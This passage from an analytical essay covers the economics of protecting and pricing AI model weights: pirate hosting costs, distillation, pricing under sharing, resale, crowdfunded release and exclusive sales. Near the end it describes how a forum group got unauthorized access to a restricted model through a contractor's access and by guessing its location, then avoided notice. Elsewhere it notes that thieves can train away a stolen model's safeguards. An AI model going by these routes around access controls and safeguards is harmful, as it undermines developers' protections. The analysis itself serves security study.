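An individual can also rent the hardware. At the highest rate SemiAnalysis gives, $2.10 per chip per hour, a server that can hold K3 costs about $17 an hour, or roughly $800 for a weekend. Many people who could never buy the server could afford that. The rental company has little reason to check which model a customer is running, but it has the customer's payment details, which could give an investigator a lead. This makes renting riskier for a pirate than using a machine at home.

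### Whether a thief could make money as a host

Dave Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that selling access to a very large stolen model wouldn't be profitable. A thief would have fewer chips than OpenAI and no economies of scale, so OpenAI could always charge less. Banerjee allows one exception, a stolen model not yet on sale to the public that offered the best performance for its price. Even then, Banerjee expects the owner to release its best model and undercut the thief. Banerjee calls the post hastily written and gives no figures, but the hosting costs of Kimi K3 can be used to check the argument.

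SemiAnalysis measured 1,622 tokens per second from each MI355X chip, or about 5.8 million an hour, while serving K3 at 50 tokens per second to each user. A very large cloud company pays about $1.50 an hour for the chip, or $0.26 per million tokens. A small customer who rents the same chip at $2.10 an hour pays $0.36 per million tokens. The large company saves about ten cents per million tokens on hardware.

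Demand matters more, because those figures assume that the chips are always busy, and a small host may have too few customers to keep them so. If it uses a tenth of the capacity it rents, its cost rises to $3.60 per million tokens. A host that expects heavy traffic also needs far more than one server. Yotta Labs (2026), which sells computing services, notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for serving K3 to customers. At $2.10 an hour each, those cost about $98,000 a month, even if nobody uses them. Banerjee's argument therefore applies strongly to a thief who has no customers yet.

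The need for hardware protects a model's owner less when the owner charges well above its running costs. Moonshot's own API charges $3 per million tokens sent and $15 per million tokens the model writes. A customer who sends nine tokens for every one received would pay $4.20 per million overall, before any discounts for repeated text. A thief could charge half of that and still make money if its chips were reasonably busy. The owner could match the thief's price, but that would halve its revenue from existing customers while it still had training costs to recover, so even a thief whose business failed could cost the owner a great deal.

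Licence fees also reduce a licensed host's advantage. Suppose a large cloud company gives Moonshot 30% of its revenue from K3, reportedly the highest share Moonshot has asked for. The company must then charge at least $0.37 per million tokens to cover the fee and $0.26 in hardware costs. An unlicensed host with equally busy chips could break even at $0.36, so the fee would cancel out the cloud company's advantage from cheaper chips.

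Banerjee's argument also assumes that customers can choose between the thief and the owner, which is not true everywhere. When Anthropic switched off two of its models worldwide in June 2026, a foreign host with a leaked copy would have had no official price to compete with. A host in a country whose courts ignore the vendor can also serve people the vendor refuses or is forbidden to serve. That host still needs chips, which Banerjee says Russia lacks, but it could start with local customers who have few alternatives.

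Some users would also choose the thief's version because it had no restrictions. Banerjee notes that someone with the weights can train away the safeguards and use the result for mass surveillance or weapons development. The owner does not sell an unrestricted version, so its cheaper hardware gives it no advantage with these users. Free models without safeguards already exist, so they would have a reason to pay the thief only if the leaked model were clearly better.

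The owner may also be unable to release a better model. If a company had held a model back because it was dangerous, releasing it to undercut a thief would spread the danger further. The owner could still cut the prices of its safer products, but these would not satisfy someone who wanted the dangerous one.

A thief could sell the file instead of hosting the model. Banerjee thinks another state might pay $100 million or more for it, but doubts that the weights are worth that much when free models are only a few months behind. A vendor that sells copies to households has at least one reason to worry less about pirate hosts than OpenAI does. Many of its customers are paying to keep their prompts at home and are unlikely to send them to a stranger.

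### Smaller versions made from the leak

People usually compress a released model. According to Faizee's *Kimi K3 GGUF*, Unsloth, which makes software for running and training models, published compressed versions of Kimi K3 on 29 July 2026, two days after Moonshot released the weights. The compressed versions still needed hundreds of gigabytes of memory.

Quantisation can't go much further than this without ruining the model. K3 is already mostly at 4 bits per weight, and Ziskind's 817 GB version averages about 2.4. The reader who had WASTE's code checked reported that its 3-bit version changed the experts' weights by about 19% on average, although the model's output stayed close to the reference in the makers' tests. To fit into 30 GB, K3 would need less than a tenth of a bit per weight.

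Distillation avoids this limit by training a much smaller model to imitate the large model's answers. It does not require a leak. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic and US officials accuse Moonshot of using Anthropic's Fable 5 in this way to train K3. But a company that offers only paid access can limit how many questions a customer asks or close an account that looks suspicious, and it can't do either to someone who runs a copy of the weights.

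One organisation with a rented cluster could therefore turn a leaked model too large to run on any home computer into a small one that people can easily share. The small model would lose some of the original's ability, but perhaps not much on a narrow task. Alibaba says its Qwen3.6-27B beats its previous flagship open model, an 807 GB download, on all the major coding tests.

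## Price: what a vendor can charge when copies can be shared

An AI model that runs on a home computer is the easiest kind to share, so a seller has to set the price knowing that several people may buy one copy together. *The Social Cost of Sharing*, a set of lecture slides by the economist Hal Varian, gives a short economic model of how far this limits the price.

### Friends who split one copy

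Suppose that every buyer values the model at *v* dollars and that an extra copy costs the vendor nothing. A group of *k* people can buy one copy at price *p* and split the cost evenly. Sharing also costs each member *t*, which stands for the trouble of finding the others, collecting the money and passing on the file, along with any guilt. Someone who buys alone gains *v* − *p*, and someone who shares gains *v* − *p*/*k* − *t*. Buying alone is at least as good when

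*v* − *p* ≥ *v* − *p*/*k* − *t*

The *v* on each side cancels, which leaves *p*(*k* − 1)/*k* ≤ *t*, or

*p* ≤ *kt*/(*k* − 1).

The right-hand side is the limit price, the highest price at which buying one's own copy is no worse than sharing. It depends on how troublesome sharing is, not on how much people like the model.

Suppose the model is worth *v* = $600 to each buyer, groups have five members and sharing costs each member $20. The limit price is then 5 × 20 ÷ 4 = $25, about 4% of *v*. At any higher price, a group does better by buying one copy and sharing it.

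The vendor can instead accept sharing and set a price for groups. Each member of a group will pay up to $580, which is the $600 the model is worth to them less $20 for the trouble of sharing, so a group of five will pay up to $2,900 for one copy. The vendor sells a fifth as many copies but earns $580 per person, only $20 less than if sharing were impossible. In this example, deterring groups earns more than selling to them only if buyers value the model at less than $45.

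The $2,900 price works only if everyone belongs to a group of five. Someone who has nobody to split the price with values the model at $600 and will not buy. Groups may also grow. Suppose the trouble of sharing rises by $5 for each extra member, which again makes $20 for a group of five. In a group of *k* people, each member's share of the price plus the trouble comes to 2,900/*k* + 5(*k* − 1) dollars, which is lowest when *k* is about 24. At that size, the vendor's revenue per person falls from $580 to $121.

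Varian also works out the vendor's best price when groups choose their own size. With these numbers, that price is about $18,300 a copy, and groups of about 60 buy it, so the vendor earns roughly $302 per person. Each buyer loses almost the same amount to the effort of sharing, which wastes about half of the model's value. This version fits strangers who organise a purchase online better than it fits a family, whose size doesn't depend on the price of software.

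### What a penalty has to achieve

A penalty raises the cost of sharing from *t* to *t* + *c*, where *c* is the expected penalty for each person who shares (the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of suffering it). The limit price rises to *k*(*t* + *c*)/(*k* − 1).

To charge the full $600, the vendor needs 600 ≤ 5(20 + *c*)/4, so *c* must be at least $460. In general, *c* must be at least *v*(*k* − 1)/*k* − *t*. The slides end with a larger bound, *v* − *t*(*k* − 1)/*k*, which gives $584 here but does not follow from the inequality.

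An expected penalty of $460 is hard to impose. If the vendor catches one sharer in a hundred, each one caught has to lose $46,000, more than many households could pay. The vendor may also be able to pursue only the member who signed the contract. If the other four agree to split any penalty with the signer, the signer's expected penalty has to be five times as large, or $2,300.

Varian points out that too small a penalty for sharing can leave the vendor worse off than no penalty. People still share, but the penalty reduces what a group will pay. The table continues the example with the vendor's revenue per person under each strategy.

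| Expected penalty per sharer | Selling to groups of five | Selling one copy each at the limit price |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $580 | $25 |
| $100 | $480 | $150 |
| $247 | about $333 | about $333 |
| $350 | $230 | about $463 |
| $460 | $120 | $600 |

A higher penalty for sharing always benefits a vendor that already prices for single buyers, but it hurts one that prices for groups until the expected penalty passes $247. Above that, the second vendor gains only if it switches to single-buyer pricing.

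### Why a public leak is worse

A public leak is sharing in a group of unlimited size. As *k* grows, *k*/(*k* − 1) approaches 1, so the vendor can charge at most *t* + *c* if it wants people to buy their own copies. In the example without a penalty, the limit price falls only from $25 to $20.

A leak hurts the vendor mainly because it can no longer sell to groups instead of individuals. Five friends who share a copy still have to buy it, so the vendor gets their money in one payment. After a leak, nobody has to buy anything. To earn $580 each from 100,000 users, the vendor would have to sell one copy for $58 million, and nobody could collect that sum because each user could leave others to pay. In *Shared Information Goods*, Bakos, Brynjolfsson and Lichtman (1998) expect large groups to have this trouble collecting money even without a leak.

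The trouble and risk of using a leaked copy vary from person to person. A company with auditors may refuse to use a pirated model, while a student may download one in ten minutes. Suppose a tenth of buyers would still pay $600 after a leak and the rest would pay no more than $20. Keeping the price at $600 would earn the vendor an average of $60 per original buyer, while cutting it to $20 would earn at most $20. The vendor should therefore keep the price, even though it loses nine-tenths of its customers. It might survive that if it had other products.

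The vendor can also make the official copy worth more than the leaked one, for example by giving support and updates only to paying customers. If updates are worth $100 to a buyer, the vendor can charge $120 after a leak, as long as the updates don't leak too.

### When sharing raises profit

Sharing among family or friends can earn the vendor more than selling to each person separately. Bakos and colleagues give an example with six buyers who value a product at $5, $7, $9, $11, $13 and $15. The best single price is $9, which four buyers pay, for $36 in total. If the buyers form pairs that each share a copy, and each pair will pay the sum of its members' values, the vendor can earn at least $40 however they pair. If the $5 buyer joins the $15 buyer, the $7 joins the $13 and the $9 joins the $11, every pair will pay $20 and the vendor earns $60.

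The gain comes from groups being more predictable than individuals. Individuals differ a lot in how much they value a product, but high and low values partly cancel out within a group, so one price suits a larger share of groups than of individuals.

Differences in group size, by contrast, reduce the vendor's revenue. Suppose six people each value a model at $10. The vendor earns $60 by selling to each of them at $10, or to three pairs at $20. But if they form groups of one, two and three, the groups will pay up to $10, $20 and $30. The best single price is then $20, at which two groups buy and the vendor earns only $40.

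In the simplest case Bakos and colleagues worked out, buyers' values are spread evenly from zero upwards. Sharing then raises profit by about 9% if everyone shares in pairs, but lowers it by about 3% if only a quarter of households are pairs and the rest are single people. In a simulation using the actual sizes of American households and an estimate of demand for information technology, sharing raised profit by 13.5%. When they used a distribution with many small groups and a few very large ones, profit fell by between 17% and 64% in five of the six demand patterns they tried. An AI model that some buyers keep to themselves and others pass around a large online community would be closer to that last case.

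How much a vendor earns from groups that share depends on how they split the price. The 1998 model assumes that keener members pay more, as when a parent buys software for the whole family. Varian (2000), in *Buying, Sharing and Renting Information Goods*, objects that people have a reason to understate how much they want the product when their share depends on it. If members split the cost evenly, each pays no more than the least keen member is willing to pay. With six buyers who value a book at $4, $5, $6, $7, $8 and $9, the vendor earns $25 from single sales and at most $24 from pairs that split evenly. Friends who pool money for a model probably split the cost evenly, so extra profit is more likely to come from families than from friends.

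The same paper identifies other cases in which sharing helps a seller, such as when passing a copy around costs less than making another. That never applies to a file, but it could apply to a model in a sealed machine. If each machine costs the vendor $5,000 to build, five households that share one save $20,000 in hardware, so the vendor and the households can all gain if sharing costs each household less than $4,000.

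A vendor can also benefit from sharing when the keenest customers buy their own copies and the others share. In the late 1970s film studios sold video tapes for nearly $100, which only wealthy people could afford, and rental shops later brought in everyone else. A model vendor could likewise sell copies to businesses and let hobbyists pool their money to buy a shared copy of the same model. The businesses would not want to share a model they had tuned on private data.

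The 1998 paper assumes that the seller has no close competitors, which is doubtful for general-purpose models in 2026.

### Whether a high price deters sharing

A high price lowers the risk of a leak mainly by reducing the number of buyers. It may also select more careful customers, since someone who can spend $50,000 on a model usually has a reputation and assets to protect. A vendor can earn $1 million from 20 buyers at $50,000 each or from 2,000 at $500. If each of the 2,000 has a 0.1% chance of leaking the model in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 86%. For 20 buyers to create the same risk, each would have to be about 95 times as likely to leak.

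But a high price also strengthens the motive to share. With the same groups of five, each member saves $60 by sharing a $100 model and $3,980 by sharing a $5,000 one, after subtracting $20 for the trouble of sharing. In the version where groups choose their own size, quadrupling the price doubles the group's size. Resale becomes tempting too, since a buyer who pays $5,000 and sells ten copies at $1,000 each makes a $5,000 profit.

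Once a buyer has paid, the price is also no deterrent to sharing the file, because the money is gone either way. The buyer has a reason to be careful only if there is still something to lose, such as future updates or prepaid money the vendor can keep.

A high price makes it expensive to buy a model just to publish it. A student who believes all models should be free may not have $5,000 to spend, but a thousand sympathisers could raise the money by giving $5 each, and after that anyone could have the model for nothing. If the model is dangerous, price is a poor way to screen buyers, because a state or a well-funded criminal group can afford it more easily than a household can.

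### Free models and the price of a paid one

A buyer who can download a free model will pay only for the difference between that model and the one on sale. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures that difference in time. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked for the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

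The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows daily until a better open model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

Other measures give longer gaps. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on tests with secret questions. Developers can tune a model to public tests, which may explain part of the difference.

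The gap is also larger for models that people can run themselves. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a September study by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, which campaigns for open models. The four-month figure compares models running on hosts' machines. On the index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on one server was 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor was 23 points below. A vendor of home-sized models therefore competes with free home-sized models and not directly with Kimi K3.1 Pro. It would have something to sell if its 17 GB model were much more capable than anyone else's.

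Suppose a vendor's model is worth $50 a month more to a buyer than the best free model of the same size, and a free rival catches up after three months. A buyer should pay at most $150 on the first day and at most $50 after two months. The motive to share also shrinks. With *v* at $150, the expected penalty the vendor needs in order to charge would-be groups of five the full value drops from $460 to $100.

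A short lead also limits how much a vendor can lose to a leak. A leak in the first week could take almost all of the vendor's sales, but a leak after the free rival arrives would take very few. Some companies already charge for access during this early period. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its API on 23 October, 12 days before it released the weights. According to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由* ("Chinese models pass 60% of companies' AI use in a year and a half: why the best open models are nearly all Chinese"), the analysis firm RedMonk finds that such delays are getting longer, increasingly for commercial reasons. Meta released the weights of Llama 2 on the day it announced the model, but waited 96 days after announcing Llama 3.1.

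Cheap online access also caps what a vendor can charge. Mozilla's July study, as reported in Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, found that using a model as good as GPT-4 cost about $20 per million tokens three years ago and costs about $0.40 now. It attributed much of the fall to open models. A household that uses a million tokens a day at that price pays about $12 a month. A $600 model would take more than four years to pay for itself, even if the household already owned a suitable computer, so the household would have to value privacy or control enough to pay extra for it.

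Prices for newer models are falling too. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, reported that the average price of a paid token on its platform fell 83% between January and November 2026, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia expands lineup*. Part of that fall may reflect customers switching to cheaper models.

People still pay for the best models. Tom's Hardware reports that closed models took 96% of model revenue on OpenRouter between May and September 2025, although cheap open models now dominate its traffic. A vendor selling copies could hope for similar loyalty only while its model was clearly ahead.

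In *"Securing Model Weights" considered pointless*, Alec Muffett uses the history of Unix, an operating system owned by the American telephone company AT&T, to argue that guarding weights will matter less as models become a commodity. Universities largely ignored the strict terms under which AT&T gave them the source code, and enthusiasts passed copies around for some twenty years. Muffett blames the decline of commercial Unix on Linux, a free replacement that became good enough around 1995, rather than on the copying. The comparison is fair for lost sales but weaker for dangerous models, because a free rival may lack the same dangerous abilities. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from K3.1 Pro's training, so a leaked model with stronger hacking skills could remain unusual long after free models had matched it in everything else.

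### Charging only the hosts

Moonshot lets anyone copy Kimi K3 and charges only the larger hosts. This works because few customers can run such a large model themselves. Most will use it through a paid service, according to Herald Business' *Kimi K3 is open-source, but most users will still pay*.

In *Kimi's Tightrope*, Graham Webster and Kevin Xu explain why Moonshot preferred releasing the weights to keeping the model closed. Its first Kimi model was closed and attracted little interest, while the open ones made the company known abroad. Moonshot also had too few chips to serve everyone and had to pause new sign-ups after K3's launch. Other hosts can meet that demand and pass part of the revenue back to Moonshot.

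By August Moonshot had signed revenue-sharing agreements with some smaller cloud platforms, but its talks with the large American ones were still at an early stage, according to Reuters' *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing*. In September Amazon began offering K3 on Bedrock, its service for businesses that build on AI models. etnet's *【ＡＩ】亞馬遜官宣接入Kimi K3，Kimi與海外雲廠商分成模式正式落地* (2026) ("Amazon announces access to Kimi K3 as revenue sharing with overseas clouds takes effect") reports that this put the revenue-sharing plan into practice, and that Alibaba's cloud has a similar deal.

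Moonshot's API prices can be used to estimate what it would earn from a share of hosting revenue. Metro Libre reports that K3.1 Pro's API costs $2 per million tokens sent and $10 per million received, a third less than K3's. A customer who sends nine tokens for each one received pays an average of $2.80 per million. If a host charges the same and passes on the reported maximum of 30%, Moonshot gets $0.84 per million, so a customer would have to use about 714 million tokens for Moonshot to earn as much as it would from selling one $600 copy. Someone who only chats with the model is very unlikely to use that many, but a company running software agents all day might do so within weeks.

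Film distributors made a similar change in the 1990s. They had been selling tapes to rental shops for $60 to $100 each, then tried charging $2 to $4 a tape and taking 40% of the rental income. Varian notes that this depended on computerised cash registers, which let distributors check how often shops rented out a tape. Moonshot also needs a way to check usage, and Reuters listed the auditing of token use among the unresolved issues in Moonshot's talks with the American cloud providers.

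Contracts with hosts also give governments something to regulate. When anyone could simply download a Kimi model and run it, a former US official doubted that the courts would let Washington forbid this, because a download might count as an exempt transfer of information. A host that pays Moonshot under a contract is plainly doing business with it, so sanctions could stop the payments. Webster and Xu see this as the drawback of the new revenue. The US Treasury secretary has said he might put Moonshot on a trade blacklist.

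Other makers of downloadable models also charge selectively. Meta's Llama licence requires a commercial agreement only from companies with more than 700 million monthly users, according to The Indian Express. In 2025 Moonshot asked for no money, and its licence for Kimi K2 only required very large products to display the model's name, as Willison (2026) recalls. Alibaba separates its models by size, according to @IT.

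| Model | Who needs a separate deal or faces limits | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama family | Companies with more than 700 million monthly users | Free under Meta's licence |
| Kimi K2 | Nobody | Free; very large products must show its name |
| Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro | Hosts with more than $20 million in yearly revenue | Free; very large products must show its name |
| Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, 2.4 trillion weights | Commercial users | Free for other uses |
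| Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, 27 billion weights | Nobody | Free under the Apache licence |

None of these licences requires households to pay, and Alibaba's split suggests why. Businesses need expensive machines or a host to use a model with 2.4 trillion weights, so Alibaba has somebody to bill. People can run the 27-billion-weight model on their own computers, so a vendor charging for it would have to collect from each of them.

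## Exclusivity: selling to few buyers

A vendor that can't collect from each household can instead sell a few copies at a high price. This can reduce the risk of a leak in two ways. Fewer people hold the file, so each can be much less careful than one of 100,000 households without raising the overall risk. A buyer that paid for an advantage over its rivals also has a reason not to leak the model, because it would lose that advantage if they got it. The first effect works with any kind of buyer, but the second requires buyers with rivals. Twenty hobbyists, for example, would lose nothing if another person got the model.

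### What resale does to the price

Even a few buyers can drive the vendor's price down sharply if they are free to resell. *Reselling Information* (Ali, Chen-Zion and Lillethun, 2020) studies a market for information with no copyright or contract to prevent resale. In its simplest example, one seller has information worth 1 to each of two buyers. Pairs of people meet at random times and split the gain from any trade evenly. If buyers can't resell, each pays 1/2 and the seller earns 1 in total.

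Now suppose that buyers can resell and that one of them already has the information. The other can get it from the original seller or from the first buyer. A seller who lets a meeting pass may lose the sale to the other seller, while a buyer who lets one pass loses only a little time. The price *p* that splits the gain from trading now evenly satisfies

*p*(1 − γ) = (1 − *p*)(1 − 2γ), so *p* = (1 − 2γ)/(2 − 3γ).

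The left side of the first equation is what the seller gains by trading now, and the right side is what the buyer gains. Here γ is the present value of $1 that a seller receives only if they meet the buyer before the other seller does. Each seller is equally likely to be next, so as meetings become more frequent and delay matters less, γ approaches 1/2 and the price approaches zero. At γ = 0.45 the price is 0.10/0.65, or about 0.15. At γ = 0.49 it is 0.02/0.53, or about 0.04.

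If each pair meets λ times a year on average and the annual discount rate is *r*, γ equals λ/(*r* + 2λ) and the price simplifies to 1/(2 + λ/*r*). A model whose value halves every six months has an *r* of about 1.4 if the loss of value is counted as discounting. The second buyer then pays about 9% of what the model is worth to them if each pair meets once a month, and about 2.5% if they meet weekly.

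The first buyer may pay almost nothing too. If both buyers expect a trade at every meeting, each would rather wait for the other to buy and then get a cheap copy. The seller can prevent this by choosing one buyer and refusing to sell to the other until the chosen one has bought. The chosen buyer then gains nothing by waiting and pays 1/2.

The seller's refusal is believable because the buyer who has to wait also prefers to wait. If the seller and this buyer traded at once, they would share a gain of 1. If they wait, the seller soon collects 1/2 from the chosen buyer, and the waiting buyer gets a copy worth 1 almost for free, for a joint gain of 3/2.

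Ali and colleagues prove that when traders meet frequently, a seller with nothing else to offer can't earn more than the price of one sale, however many buyers there are. The seller can charge a substantial price only until the first sale, because after that someone else has the information too. If 20 companies each value a model at $100,000 and split the gain evenly with the vendor, the vendor earns $50,000, compared with $1 million if buyers couldn't resell the model.

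This is close to a worst case for a sale to companies. A bank that has signed a contract is unlikely to offer its copy to every other bank it meets, and anything that makes resale slower or riskier has the same effect as a smaller λ. The model may be too optimistic for hobbyists, because it assumes buyers charge for copies that many of them would give away.

### Collecting the money before release

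Ali and colleagues' remedy is to make the other buyers pay before anyone gets the information. In the two-buyer example, the seller first sells a single token that has no use of its own. The buyer without the token must then buy the information first, at a price of 1/2. The token holder waits for that sale and then buys a copy for almost nothing. Holding the token therefore saves a buyer about 1/2, and because there is only one, buyers will pay about that much for it. The seller earns roughly 1/2 from the token and 1/2 from the information, as much as if nobody could resell.

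With 20 buyers, the seller sells 19 tokens, then sells the information to the one buyer without a token. In the example of the 20 companies, that brings back the full $1 million. The seller doesn't need to promise anything, because releasing the information early would end the demand for tokens. A public list of who has paid would work as well as tokens.

A seller could also divide the information into pieces that are useless alone and sell each to a different buyer. A weights file divides easily, so 20 companies could each buy a twentieth of the layers and then exchange copies.

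The scheme works only if all the buyers are present at the start. A household that hears of the model a month later can get it for almost nothing, and the seller may earn nothing from that household. Twenty invited companies could plausibly all pay in advance, but a seller to households doesn't know how many buyers it will have, so it can't know how many tokens to sell.

### Crowdfunded release

Crowdfunding also collects the money before release, and the seller doesn't need to know who the buyers are. The cryptographers Kelsey and Schneier proposed it for books and music in *Electronic Commerce and the Street Performer Protocol* because they expected copyright to become very hard to enforce. For example, an author announces that the next novel in a series will come out once readers have donated $100,000. The author then publishes the novel free for everyone.

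An author gives a publisher the manuscript of a novel in advance, and the publisher holds the donations in escrow. Each donor gets a signed certificate that obliges the publisher to repay the donation with interest if the novel hasn't appeared by a set date. The publisher can also check that the work is worth the money. For an AI model, an independent laboratory could hold the weights and publish test results before anyone donates.

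The weak point is the same as when a large group tries to buy one copy together, since people can leave the paying to others. Suppose 20,000 people would each have to give $25 to reach $500,000. One person's $25 decides the outcome only if the total would otherwise fall short by $25 or less, so each has a reason to keep the money and hope the others pay. In Ali and colleagues' scheme, by contrast, a buyer who doesn't buy a token may be the one who has to pay for the first copy.

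Kelsey and Schneier suggest offering donors small rewards, such as a raffle for lunch with the author, and releasing a novel in chapters so that donors see results quickly. In their example, chapter four comes out once donations reach $1,000. A vendor can't usefully release half a model, but could release a small version when donations reach a low goal and the full version later.

Makers of image models already do something similar on Civitai, a model-sharing website. Civitai's *Introducing Early Access* describes a period during which people need to pay in Buzz, the site's own currency, to download a new model or make pictures with it. A creator can also set a donation goal, and the model becomes free for everyone when donors reach it or when the period ends, whichever comes first. Donors therefore pay to have the model sooner, whereas Kelsey and Schneier's author can withhold the novel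 for good.

Civitai still offered early access in November 2026, according to Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026). Creators can also sell "gated" versions of a model, and since that month they have been able to share links that give up to 100 people each the same access buyers get, for free. In October Civitai began refusing uploads of a file that another creator already has on the site, but this can't stop someone from posting the file elsewhere.

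Paid downloads do end up on other sites. In *Civitai models replicated on other platforms*, a complaint to Civitai, the creator Adel_AI describes finding the early-access model Fluxmania V5 free on a rival platform, Tensor.Art, a few hours after its release. Tensor.Art removed it on request, but Adel_AI says that such requests usually get no response. Adel_AI proposes that Civitai let people use a model only on Civitai's own machines until early access ends and allow downloads afterwards.

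OnomaAI had the same trouble with Illustrious XL v1.0, an illustration model it first offered as a paid download. Other people reposted the weights free on Hugging Face. AngelBottomless, one of the model's developers, replied there in *Hello, this is author of Illustrious series* that training had cost a lot of money, that the company had always planned an open release, and that similar incidents with version 0.1 had delayed the company's work for several months. One user answered, "Downloaded, cry about it". Another said that preventing leaks was nearly impossible but that people who wanted to support the company would pay anyway.

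The company kept to its plan. The page for the next version, *Illustrious XL*, sets out three stages for each model: exclusive, early access and open source. It also advertises a website where customers can make pictures with the models, including several that OnomaAI doesn't offer elsewhere. OnomaAI later published the v1.0 weights itself (*Illustrious XL v1.0*), so its loss was limited to some of the income from the paid period. It hasn't said how much that was, so we can't tell from this case whether a paid period is worth having when copies leak this fast.

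A donation goal avoids that loss because the maker has the money before anyone has the file. But it guarantees that the model will spread, since donors are paying for a release to everyone. That suits a maker whose only worry is income. For a dangerous model it would be worse than an ordinary sale, where the vendor can refuse to sell to someone it distrusts. The token scheme has the same drawback, because it works by letting the price of a copy fall to almost nothing after the first sale.

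### Buyers who lose if others get the model

The buyers discussed so far have no reason to mind who else has the information. Ali and colleagues don't consider buyers who do mind, but they cite work by Shigeo Muto from 1986 and 1990 on how the harm a buyer suffers when others have the information can deter them from reselling it.

A simple calculation shows when that deterrent is strong enough. Suppose the firms that hold a model earn $10 million of extra profit from it in total and share it equally. If one of them sells a copy to a firm that doesn't have the model, the seller's own share shrinks, and the buyer will pay at most what its new share is worth.

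| Firms holding the model | Profit for each | What a holder loses if one more firm gets it | Most the new firm would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| 2 | $5 million | $1.67 million | $3.33 million |
| 5 | $2 million | $0.33 million | $1.67 million |
| 20 | $0.5 million | about $24,000 | about $476,000 |

A single holder gains nothing by selling. If competition also shrinks the total, say to $6 million with two firms, the holder would lose $7 million and could charge at most $3 million, so it would guard the model carefully. With 20 holders, a firm that resells can make up to about $450,000, because the other 19 bear nearly all of the harm. The newcomer would pay less if it expected more firms to follow, but one of many holders would still have more reason to resell than a single holder. A vendor that relies on buyers' interest in secrecy should therefore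 sell to one firm, or at most a few, in each market. Each buyer would then want to keep the model from its rivals, although a bank would lose little by giving its copy to a drug company.

When more traders act on the same information, their trades move prices towards the level the information implies, and each trader makes less from it. Anat Admati and Paul Pfleiderer, who studied this problem in 1986 and 1990, found that a seller may earn more by giving traders less accurate versions, each with different errors. A vendor of a forecasting model could do much the same by training each buyer's copy slightly differently, so that the buyers would not all make the same trades.

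Their second paper compares selling information directly with selling shares in a fund that trades on it. The closest equivalent to the fund in AI is paid access, which lets customers use a model without receiving its weights.

A trading firm that buys a model for predicting prices is harmed if its competitors get it. The same would be true of a drug company that buys a model to find promising molecules before its rivals do. A company that uses a general model to answer customers' emails has much less to lose, because its rivals can probably do the job nearly as well with a free one.

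No price or contract term gives hobbyists the interest in secrecy that competitors have, and hobbyists may even gain when others get the model. More users write more guides, software and improved versions, as happened after LLaMA leaked, so a hobbyist with the only copy would be worse off than one among thousands of users. Ali and colleagues also mention cases in which people benefit when others adopt the same technology.

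An exclusive buyer also has to worry that the vendor, which still has the weights, will sell them again. A contract in which the vendor promises not to do so works better than a contract with thousands of households, because the buyer has only one company to watch, and that company has assets. Microsoft, for instance, got such a promise with its GPT-3 licence.

A company's employees may not share its interest in secrecy. The employee who leaked Mistral's model worked for a customer that presumably didn't want the leak, and a trading firm's engineer may care little about the firm's advantage after changing jobs. To protect that advantage, the firm has to limit who can open the file, which it will do only if the advantage is worth the trouble.

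### Apple's reported access to Gemini

Google's deal with Apple is the most prominent current arrangement that may put a leading model on a customer's machines. Apple has announced that Google's Gemini models will power Siri and other features. *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini* collects press reports of the terms, many of which the companies haven't confirmed. Bloomberg reported that Apple will pay about $1 billion a year and use a version of Gemini with 1.2 trillion weights that Google modified to run on Apple's servers. The Financial Times reported that the deal is a cloud-computing contract, not a licence.

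The technology blogger Gruber (2026) quotes a March 2026 report in The Information that Apple has "complete access" to Gemini in its own data centres and can use it to train smaller models, some small enough to run on Apple's devices. 9to5Mac's *New details on Apple-Google AI deal revealed, including Gemini changes* also covers the report, which described the partnership as deeper than previously known.

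If this is right, Google has put one of its most valuable models inside another company's buildings. Apple still wouldn't be an exclusive buyer, because Google also sells access to Gemini to anyone through its own services. It is also unclear from "complete access" whether Apple's engineers can copy the weights as an ordinary file or can only run and train with them on machines Google has approved.

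Apple has good reasons to protect the model either way. It pays every year for something Google could withdraw, and a leak would help competing phone makers. But once Apple puts the small models on customers' devices, millions of people will have a file derived from Gemini, and one such file, Google's own Gemini Nano, has already proved easy to copy.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's attempt to restrict Claude Mythos Preview to about 40 companies is evidence about whether selecting customers keeps others out, although as far as is publicly known none of the companies received the weights. A handful of people in a private online forum began using the model the day Anthropic announced the limited release, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026).

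One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. Fortune reported that the group used this person's access and guessed where the model was located online. They based the guess on knowledge of Anthropic's past practices from an earlier leak at Mercor, a start-up that helps train AI models.

Spider's Web's *Ich technologia miała być ściśle tajna. Internet już znalazł dziurę* ("Their technology was supposed to be top secret. The internet has already found a hole") says that the group's members look for information about unreleased models, partly by searching public code sites, and collect it on a private server on the chat service Discord. They gave Mythos simple jobs, such as making websites, to reduce the chance that Anthropic would notice. Anthropic said it had no evidence that anyone had reached its main systems or the model's infrastructure.

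Restricting the model reduced the number of users but made it more attractive to people who collect what others can't have. A vendor with 20 buyers would also have to worry about each buyer's contractors, whom the buyers may not identify.

Anthropic or its supplier could end the group's access, as with the key that an xAI employee exposed. If the group had held a copy of the weights, neither company could have cut them off, and Anthropic would have had no usage records in which to notice the group.

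## Technical locks on weights that run on the buyer's machine

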